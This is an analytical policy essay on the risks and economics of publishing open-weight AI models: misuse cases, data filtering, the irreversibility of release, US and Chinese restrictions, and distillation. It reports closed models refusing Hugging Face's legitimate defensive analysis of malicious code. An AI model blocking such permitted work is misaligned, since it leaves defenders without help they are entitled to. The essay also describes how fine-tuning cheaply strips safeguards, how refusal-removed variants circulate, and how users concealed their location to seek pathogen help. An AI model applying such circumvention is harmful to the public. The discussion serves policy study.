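The best-documented harm from open weights is still the abusive images that Kapoor and colleagues examined. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

Fewer confirmed cases involve text models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open-weight models adapted specifically for malicious tasks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of a private copy, so a host could in principle have noticed it.

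Some reports of criminal use turn out to be false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, but it was a prototype made by researchers at New York University. Hugging Face lists at least 8,000 models under a common label for versions with their refusals removed. That number is also poor evidence of crime, since some people download these models for fiction, for security research or to avoid being lectured.

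The record of misuse is longer and more detailed for closed models. In the intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work. In September 2026, in a disclosure about biological weapons, Anthropic described five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*.

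Closed models could account for more of the public cases even if people misused both kinds equally. If 100 people asked a closed model for help with a toxin and another 100 asked private copies of an open-weight one, the closed model's developer might detect 30 of its users and publish details of five. Nobody would detect the users of the private copies unless the police found their computers. The public record would then contain five cases for the closed model and none for the open-weight one. The records do show that attackers have used both kinds of model and don't need published weights to get help.

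### Safeguards that survive release

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The most promising approach so far is filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of retraining (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). When outside teams tested safeguards added after training, including some designed to resist tampering, the safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

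OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data was less successful. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain such differences. Halving the material on a subject is much milder than trying to remove all of it.

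Specialised biological models are a harder test of data filtering because their users often have the data that was left out. Researchers have used the Evo models, which were trained on genetic sequences, to design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers sometimes cite such filtering to justify publishing weights.

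Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that justification in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a family of models that predict features of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered versions did worse on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but almost as well as the unfiltered versions on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost about $80 even for the largest model.

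For comparison, Maiwald and colleagues cite a figure of up to 10,000 retraining steps, covering 305 million tokens, to undo filtering in a language model. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding the right material to retrain on, but nobody has yet measured how much that would slow someone down. For viral proteins, it would slow a biologist very little, because scientists share sequences in public databases.

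O'Brien and colleagues found another gap in filtering. A model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web for such sources themselves. A novice who doesn't know which papers matter might still get less help from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

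Researchers at Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio have worked on modular training, which keeps sensitive knowledge in a separable part of the model. A developer could then sell access to the full model and publish a version without that part, instead of training two models. If the method works at scale, it would make withholding dangerous abilities cheaper. Anyone with the missing data could still try to train the published version on it.

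The other methods that Casper and colleagues discuss are less developed. When developers teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, the effect tends not to carry over to differently worded questions. Hidden marks in the weights might help investigators identify which model a criminal used, but only after the harm is done. Developers could keep a small part of the model on their own servers, but the model would no longer be open-weight, and outsiders might reconstruct the missing part. There is also no standard way to test whether a safeguard will hold, which tempts developers to choose safeguards that look good on the easiest tests.

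Filtering training data has so far done little to reduce models' cybersecurity skills. Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this had only a limited effect, probably because general programming skill makes up for much of the missing data.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence that open weights help defenders is a single case. In July 2026, Hugging Face switched to open-weight models after closed ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked its investigation.

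Hugging Face probably didn't need the most capable model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the company may well have done much of the work with models about as capable as GLM-5.2. A somewhat weaker model was more useful than a stronger one that wouldn't examine malicious code. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 because its safeguards allowed help with developing attacks, but defenders need much the same help to understand an attack.

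The case has limits as evidence. Hugging Face has expert staff and its business depends on open models, so a small hospital might not manage the same switch. Closed developers could also have given the company special access, but someone would have had to check and approve the request during an emergency.

### Biology and cybersecurity

In biology, the evidence that open weights add danger is still indirect. Published models contain a great deal of biological knowledge, and Steph Guerra's team at RAND found the ones it tested broadly comparable with frontier models. But the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow a government with a weapons programme. The added danger therefore comes mainly from individuals and small groups whom the provider of a closed model would have refused or reported.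 Publishing the weights could add a serious risk if current models help these people in the laboratory as much as they help novices with computer-based tasks. It adds little risk if the 2025 trial result still holds, because the few who succeed with a model would mostly have succeeded without one.

The danger is better established in cybersecurity, though the worst outcomes are probably less severe. Open-weight models can already carry out long simulated attacks without help, and real attackers have used them. How much danger they add depends on the target. The best closed models are a bigger threat to a bank with a security team, because they still find and exploit flaws that Kimi K3 could not. For a dental clinic running old software, cheap open-weight models are the bigger threat because an attacker can afford to try thousands of clinics.

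## Whether the irreversibility of release should decide the matter

Researchers don't yet know how much danger current open-weight models add in biology, and their estimates for cybersecurity go out of date within months. Some people see this uncertainty as a reason to keep weights private, because a developer can always publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. They argue that a decision to release should therefore have to meet a higher standard than a decision to withhold.

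Companies that support open weights accept that release is irreversible. Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the industry letter, yet Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper in which they warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just published two open-weight models, also describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It wants developers to release models in stages and choose "the most open option the evidence supports". People disagree mainly about how much irreversibility should raise the standard for release.

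### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the choice between developing land and preserving it when the value of preservation is uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while waiting keeps both options open.

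An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing a forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out the option of waiting, learning more and then deciding. Clearing now makes sense only if it is also better than waiting, which is a stricter test. Economists call the gain from waiting for information quasi-option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the chance to act on later information never has negative value, even for people who care only about average outcomes and don't mind risk. But a landowner who waits for that information before farming gives up a period's crops, which can be worth more than the information.

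### A two-period example

Suppose publishing a model would bring its users a benefit of, say, $6 billion in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous, in which case publishing it causes $100 billion of harm in the second period.

- Releasing it now is worth 12 minus an expected harm of 10, which is 2.
- Never releasing it is worth 0.
- Waiting one period and releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 6, which is 5.4.

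Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is better than both. If the developer waits, its users lose the first period's benefit of 6 and have a 10% chance of losing the second period's too, an expected loss of another 0.6. But everyone avoids an expected harm of 10. The net gain over releasing now is 3.4, which is the quasi-option value.

The example also shows how much the option to wait should raise the standard for release. If the developer had to release now or never, it should release whenever the chance of danger is below 12%. If it can wait, the limit falls to about 6.4%. At a 1% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 11 and waiting is worth 5.94, so the developer should release now, even though release is just as irreversible at that level of risk.

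Irreversibility therefore makes the standard for release stricter, but the decision still depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. The OECD describes a similar result from a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it, but that this mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits well.

Delaying a release helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes him, along with a warning from Anthropic that month that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" with the company's current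 methods.

If the tests miss half of all dangerous models, the developer will publish those models by mistake, and waiting is worth only 0.7. Waiting is better than releasing now only if the tests catch at least about 64% of dangerous models. The tests don't have to prove that any model is safe, so Krueger's criticism weakens the case for waiting without refuting it.

A developer can also learn by selling access to the closed model first and watching how people use it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but only for the 11 days between announcing the model and publishing its weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Eleven days is probably too short to detect careful misuse, let alone fix the cause and test the model again.

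Waiting also has to end, because a developer who never returns to the decision has in effect chosen never to release, which in the example is worse than releasing now. The Manhattan Institute observes that leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Closed access brings them subscription revenue and user data whether or not it improves security, so they have little reason to stop waiting. *Beyond the Binary* also found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish advanced models. Setting a date for a new decision would solve part of this problem.

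### When someone else publishes an equal model

A forest has one owner, but several developers may be able to make equally capable models. Let q be the chance that another developer publishes an equal model while the first one waits, before anyone knows whether such models are dangerous. If that happens, users get a benefit of 6 in the second period but the expected harm is still 10, so the outcome is worth minus 4.

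Waiting is therefore worth 5.4 × (1 − q) − 4q, or 5.4 − 9.4q. Releasing now is still worth 2, so it is the better choice when q is above about 0.36, because waiting then prevents the harm too rarely to make up for the lost period of benefits.

The release lag, or "policymaking runway", gives a rough idea of q, the chance that someone publishes an equal model. Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones in four to seven months on AISI's cybersecurity tests, so q is probably low during a month of testing and high over a year. But a model with an equal score isn't always an equal substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a model may be good enough to find software flaws without being good enough to carry out an intrusion on its own.

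The calculation also assumes that a second public model adds no further harm, which many people dispute. The second model may be easier to run, or better at a particular task, and some attackers may never have tried the first. A model that adds almost nothing for a state agency may be the first one an amateur can use.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a second dangerous model adds 50% to the harm done by the first. Releasing now is worth minus 0.5 instead of 2, while waiting is still worth 0.7 because the developer doesn't publish a model it knows to be dangerous. If the second model adds 60% or more, waiting is at least as good as releasing now, however likely the other release is. The argument that someone else will publish anyway is therefore strongest when the two models are close substitutes for the same attackers.

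That argument can also be self-fulfilling. Two cautious developers might each release now because they expect the other to publish, for an outcome worth no more than 2. If they had trusted each other to wait, the outcome would have been worth 5.4. A rule that bound both developers would lower q, but a rule that bound only American developers would lower it less, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

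Developers can also use the waiting period to help defenders prepare, for example by giving some of them early access. How much this helps depends on whether defenders or attackers are quicker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates that a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time if attackers take three months on average to find a substitute and defenders take two years to put protection in place. Extending the head start indefinitely hardly helps, because attackers usually find a substitute before the protection is ready.

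### Market power can also be hard to undo

Supporters of open weights reply that withholding them also does lasting damage. If a few companies control the best models for long enough, competitors may close and customers may build their businesses around the survivors. Publishing weights years later would not bring those competitors back. The signatories of the industry letter warned that relying on a few closed models leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers" (Microsoft, 2026).

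Calling both harms irreversible doesn't settle which is worse. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) noted that the term is poorly defined and that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. It is more useful to ask how large each harm would be and how quickly it could become permanent.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD notes that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, while delay allows irreversible warming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points are near. It reports that realistic estimates usually favour early action.

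The market for models seems to fit the case for waiting better. Safety tests take weeks or months, and customers still switch models quickly, as the rapid rise of open-weight models on Vercel's service showed. Power over chips and cloud computing lasts longer, but open weights do the least to reduce it.

Suppose, in the example, that lasting market concentration would cause a loss of 100, the same as the dangerous model. Waiting one period would then be the worse choice only if it raised the chance of such concentration by more than 3.4 percentage points. One developer's delay of a few months is unlikely to raise it that much, but the increase could easily be larger if every leading developer kept its weights private indefinitely. The market-power reply is therefore a good argument against never publishing weights, but a weak one against waiting for test results.

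A stronger version of the reply is that concentration could be catastrophic too. A company or government with exclusive control of the most capable AI might escape the courts, elections and competitors that normally restrain it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists three possible one-time losses from closed access: political capture, a break-in at the provider, and a failure that affects all its customers at once. Its main calculation sets these losses at zero. When the author varied them, closed access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases where they were smallest and in 12.7% where they were largest. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they show that the case for closed access can depend on leaving these losses out.

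Amodei shares part of this worry. His main fear is an authoritarian government with powerful AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called the choice between concentrated power and wide distribution a false one.

Open weights may not protect against that kind of concentration. If a government has 100,000 chips and its opponents have 100, both can run the same published model, but the government can run a thousand times as many copies. It could also keep its best model secret. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) likewise argues that open weights are no panacea for making AI more democratic.

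Governments can also limit a company's power with measures such as competition law and independent inspection of its models. These are slow, but they can work after the company has become powerful, whereas nobody can inspect or break up thousands of private copies of a model. However, a company could become influential enough to stop the authorities from using these measures. That is a reason to set up independent oversight early, whatever the policy on weights.

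### How much of a release governments could undo

Irreversibility is often a matter of degree. The OECD points out that a cleared forest may grow back, but with different plants and animals. Governments might similarly undo part of a release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that attackers need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that an American ban could reach all of these. It compares such a ban to gun control, which can make the public safer without disarming every criminal.

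The largest models are the best candidates for such a ban. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres, so few people could run it as recommended without a host. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also thinks that controls can still work after publication, but only at chokepoints that users can't easily avoid.

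Removing a model's files from the main sites would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The sites also could not easily find every new upload. People fine-tune, merge, compress and repackage models, as Help Net Security notes, and an altered file no longer matches the original's cryptographic signature.

Moonshot's recommendation is also for fast, reliable service, which an attacker may not need. K3's weights fit in the memory of a handful of expensive desktop computers, though the model would run slowly. Developers often publish smaller versions too, and DeepSeek released six along with R1. Cloud companies could refuse to offer a banned model, but a customer can install one on a plain rented server, and the cloud company may not know.

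Controls on hosts would work worst against the most severe danger, biological weapons. Someone trying to make one might need only a few hundred answers over several months, which one slow machine could provide. The controls would be a serious obstacle for a criminal who wants to attack thousands of clinics at once, because that attack needs a great deal of computing.

A ban would also take the model away from people who obey the law. In the example, if the model proves dangerous and the government bans it after the first period, lawful users lose their second period of benefits, while the ban prevents only part of the harm. For releasing now to match waiting, the ban would have to prevent 40% of the harm. A ban might do that for mass attacks on small businesses, but it is hard to believe it would for a weapon made by one careful person.

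Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments would ban open-weight AI long before hacking could destroy the internet. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme predictions about cyberattacks, since governments could stop new releases and defenders could repair their software. The author finds biological terrorism more frightening but takes some comfort in the fact that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. That comfort is limited, because the main fear is that a capable model would make up for their lack of skill.

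### Whether old models stop being dangerous

Published models also become outdated, so the consequences of a release may not last as long as the files do. This argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where defenders with newer models can find and repair the flaws that an older model would exploit, though those repairs do not protect a clinic that never updates its software.

In biology, a better model doesn't make an old one less useful to an attacker. A model that can help a novice grow a virus today will still be able to in five years. It may also become more dangerous, because people can fine-tune it or connect it to better tools, and cheaper hardware will let more people run it. Some people also keep using old models when better ones are available, as many users of older Kimi models did after K3 arrived.

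If outdated models did lose most of their importance, they would also do less for competition. A company that keeps its copy of a three-year-old model can go on using it if the supplier withdraws it, but the model is a poor alternative to the best closed one. Ageing therefore reduces the lasting benefit of a release as well as the harm, and in biology it probably reduces the benefit faster. The danger from an old model would fall if something else made an attack harder, such as every DNA supplier checking its orders.

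## Restrictions when the leading open-weight models are Chinese

People often call two different measures a ban on open weights. A government can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, or it can limit the use of weights that are already public by banning people from hosting or downloading them. The difference matters more now that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

A government can limit releases only by developers under its authority. The United States could forbid Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it has no such power over Moonshot and a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, the United States can only limit what people under its jurisdiction do with them.

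If Washington barred American companies from using Chinese models, a furniture retailer in Ohio that answers customers' emails with Kimi would have to stop, and would probably pay more for an American model. A gang that uses the same weights to write malware is already breaking the law and would carry on. The ban would mainly shield American AI companies from competition, as Amodei pointed out in his July statement on Anthropic's website. His argument is more persuasive because Anthropic would be among the companies protected.

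An American limit on open-weight releases would also do little to hinder attackers as long as they could download Chinese weights that were as good or better. The table compares five possible restrictions.

| Restriction | Who must obey | Attackers it would hinder | Companies it would shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bars American developers from publishing very capable weights | Developers such as Meta and Amazon | Few, while equally capable Chinese weights are public | Closed developers and Chinese open-weight developers |
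| US bars American businesses from using Chinese weights | Law-abiding companies | Almost none | American developers, open and closed |
| US bars American hosts and websites from offering Chinese weights | Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face | Those who need a lot of computing and can't get it elsewhere | American developers and foreign hosts |
| US bars Chinese models from government systems | Federal agencies | Almost none | American suppliers to the government |
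| China refuses licences to publish its best weights abroad | Chinese developers | Those who would have used the new weights | American developers |

The better reason for limiting use is that a Chinese model might have hidden flaws that harm whoever runs it. The House committees that investigated Chinese models warned in November that ordinary security tests might miss them. Uren found this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered their files. That risk could justify keeping Chinese models out of military networks or power stations, but it is a weak reason to stop the furniture retailer from using them.

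### Washington's debate in 2026

The Trump administration had considered limiting the use of Chinese models well before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July and based on unnamed sources, describes four plans from the previous year:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.
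- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory on Chinese developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- In summer 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

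Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. According to PPC Land, another of Axios' sources said that leading AI developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

Congress took up the subject on 29 April 2026, when the chairmen of two House committees opened a joint investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) mentions both the growing use of cheap Chinese models and the suspicion that their developers had copied American ones. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, if their developers agree.

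Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days the press reported that officials were again considering restrictions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists ideas including using emergency economic powers against transactions involving Chinese models, barring the models from government systems, and having intelligence agencies send warning letters. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that officials had also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

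Start-ups objected first, in a letter that Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published on 22 July. The letter, quoted in Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, called a ban "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not face. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. Because the survey covers only one investor's network, it is weak evidence about start-ups in general, but it does show who a use ban would hurt. The industry letter, whose signatories included much larger companies, followed on 24 July. The Decoder reports that after the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

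On 4 August officials presented the finished testing framework to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it covers only closed models, which developers can submit voluntarily before release. Officials also specified that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after release. The Standard in Hong Kong relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too.

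A voluntary scheme was unlikely to bind Moonshot, which has little to gain from American officials' goodwill. But the exemption also covered American open-weight developers, whom officials could have asked to take part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than they feared Chinese rivals. If so, their view was close to Khan's in 2024.

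The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models. If the scheme remained voluntary, this would mainly affect American developers such as Meta and Nvidia.

The House committees published their report on 20 November. They recommended stricter chip controls, action against distillation and a national programme to build American open-weight models. According to Uren, the programme would offer developers public computing, shared testing facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training, and federal agencies would provide steady demand by buying the resulting models. The committees also suggested a prize contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

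Uren thought this was the best idea in the report, because American companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. Amazon published Ergo soon afterwards, but by Raschka's count it was still 12 weeks further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The programme would serve competition much better than a use ban, but it would not reduce misuse, because attackers can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones. The shared testing facilities might identify a dangerous model before release, but someone would still need the authority to stop its publication.

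### What export controls can reach

Export controls limit what leaves a country, or what its companies supply to foreigners. They work fairly well on chips and chipmaking equipment, which are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. They can also cover weights that a developer keeps private, for example by requiring a licence to copy them to a data centre abroad.

American export controls don't cover published weights, because they generally exempt technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes this exemption from a rule on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) calculations. Under that rule, which the Trump administration later decided not to enforce, a developer would have needed a licence to send secret weights to a foreign partner, but not to publish the same weights online.

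Export controls are also a poor way to stop Americans from using foreign models. A Texas company that downloads Kimi is importing it, and Just Security calls applying export controls to imports "puzzling". The Entity List has the same limitation. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, yet The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Z.ai's models are available through Amazon's cloud service.

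Governments can cut off access to a closed model more easily than to an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, officials cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of to chips. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the order came in an unpublished letter. A second letter exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

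It is less clear whether existing law was meant for this. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bipartisan bill that would authorize the Commerce Department to control exports of AI systems, which suggests its sponsors thought the department's powers were incomplete.

The order could only work on a closed model, so it put closed developers at a disadvantage to open-weight ones. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. Z.ai can't have trained and prepared the model in a day, so the order didn't cause the release. But foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable had an obvious reason to consider GLM-5.2.

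Chip controls affect open-weight models before release, while developers are still training them. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access, according to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fewer chips should delay or weaken Chinese models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. That gives defenders more time, but it also shields American developers from their cheapest competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, so the controls don't affect it.

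### Distillation: theft or a way into the market?

Amodei and other critics of Chinese developers say distillation lets those developers get around the chip controls. Learning from a stronger model's answers takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a company with few chips can build a better model than it otherwise could. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but can't put them ahead.

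Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports. Anthropic later told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it has access to its own account records. By contrast, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

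Suppose a start-up pays $100,000 for 10 billion tokens of answers from a closed model, at $10 per million, and training on those answers saves it $30 million in computing and failed experiments. The closed developer has received $100,000 for answers worth 300 times as much to a rival that can now undercut it.

The start-up paid the advertised price for every answer, and the developer still has its model, but to the developer this looks like theft, especially if the start-up used fake accounts to hide what it was doing. The start-up did break the developer's terms, which commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing one. A competition regulator might worry about those terms, because if all the leading developers impose them, customers can't use any leading model's answers to build a rival.

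Patent law involves the same choice between rewarding the inventor and letting rivals copy, and the compromise is to grant exclusive rights for a limited time. Nothing comparable exists for the outputs of AI models, so developers set the rules in their own terms of service.

On 24 July the White House accepted small-scale distillation but called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The industry letter's signatories and Amodei both wanted targeted remedies, so they agree more than the accusations suggest. It is harder to settle whether a company may distil openly and on a large scale in order to compete.

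The House committees' proposal for lawful access would allow this for approved American open-weight developers. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist it fiercely. If those companies could set the fee or refuse access, entrants would again depend on the companies they hoped to challenge, so ensuring a fair price would probably require some government supervision.

Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. A legal ban on distillation would easily reach a start-up in Boston, but would have more trouble with a foreign company using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic acknowledges, in a footnote summarised by PPC Land, that it can often identify such accounts only after much of the distillation has happened. If enforcement did work, it would probably lengthen the release lag, giving defenders more time before dangerous abilities became public. Restricting distillation is one of the few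 measures that might both protect closed developers' revenue and reduce misuse.

### China's own limits on release

China's government is best placed to limit the release of the leading open-weight models. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to their list of prohibited or restricted exports. The draft would cover the weights of models above certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ calculations in training, or a top-ten place in relevant world rankings. The Straits Times instead reports that the size and ranking thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", which Chinese law defines broadly.

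A ministry spokesperson justified the controls by citing the risk that criminals or hostile groups would use the models to attack critical infrastructure, a reason Western safety researchers would recognise. But the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and provides for simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports of open-source AI. If officials approve every open-weight release automatically, the controls won't prevent any misuse.

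Chinese developers were still publishing large models after the proposal. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the proposed size threshold, on 4 November. This is some evidence that Beijing did not intend to end open releases at once, though it could refuse licences later.

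### Countries that depend on both suppliers

The June order showed other countries the danger of relying on American services. At a G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned President Trump about what would follow if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Open weights seem to solve this problem, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government already holds.

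Several countries have built on Chinese weights for national projects. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some government funding and launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that adopting Chinese weights uncritically replaces one dependency with another. In June, CNAS (2026) went further and argued that widespread adoption gives the Chinese government leverage even if it takes no action.

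A downloaded model creates some dependency on its supplier, but much less than a service does. Suppose an Indonesian hospital group buys access to an American model for its records office and runs a Chinese model on its own computers for its pharmacies. If the US government cuts off the service, the records office stops work that day. If the Chinese government stops new releases, the pharmacies are unaffected at first, but a year later the group must either keep using an old model or pay to switch to another.

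Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University made a similar point in August, warning in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) that China could one day stop giving updates to companies such as Airbnb. Five Democratic senators had argued that unpredictable American policy was driving customers to Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that the unpredictability made the problem worse, but thought that price and the freedom to fine-tune mattered more. That is probably true of businesses, but governments have more reason to worry about being cut off.

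The October proposal made his warning more concrete. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for openness and discussed what the proposal could mean for countries that want control over their own AI. Shivam reports that the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and paid interfaces. If officials refused licences for weights, foreign customers could still use the best Chinese models, but only on terms that the developer or Beijing could change at any time. They would be in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

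Even a country with its own copy of the weights needs computers to run them, and most of the best chips are American. Countries can reduce the risks of relying on foreign suppliers by having several sources of both weights and chips, which is one reason open-weight releases from Meta, Amazon and Mistral matter abroad even when they trail the Chinese models. An American limit on releases would remove some of those alternatives and leave other countries more dependent on China.

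## Whether marginal-risk thresholds can reconcile the two sides

Most of the restrictions that officials in Washington and Beijing have considered depend on who made a model, how large it is or who wants to use it. A capability threshold would instead depend on what the model can do. Developers could freely publish the weights of models below a set level of danger, but would have to keep the weights of models above it private.

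A threshold appeals to both sides because it would give each most of what it wants. So far the competition benefits of open weights have gone mostly to downstream businesses, such as the dental start-up, that get cheaper models. Few of those businesses need a model that can help someone grow a virus. Supporters of the misuse case mostly want developers to withhold a small number of very capable models. To set a threshold, people have to agree on how to measure the danger, and the usual proposal is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to the risk that already exists.

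### One model, four verdicts

A hypothetical developer wants to publish a model called Heron. Testers give beginners a harmless laboratory exercise that requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon, and 30% succeed with Heron's help. The rule forbids publishing any model that raises the success rate by more than five percentage points. The table compares Heron with four baselines, using invented figures.

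| Baseline | Beginners who succeed with it | What Heron adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 20 points | Keep private |
| Best existing open-weight model | 28% | 2 points | Publish |
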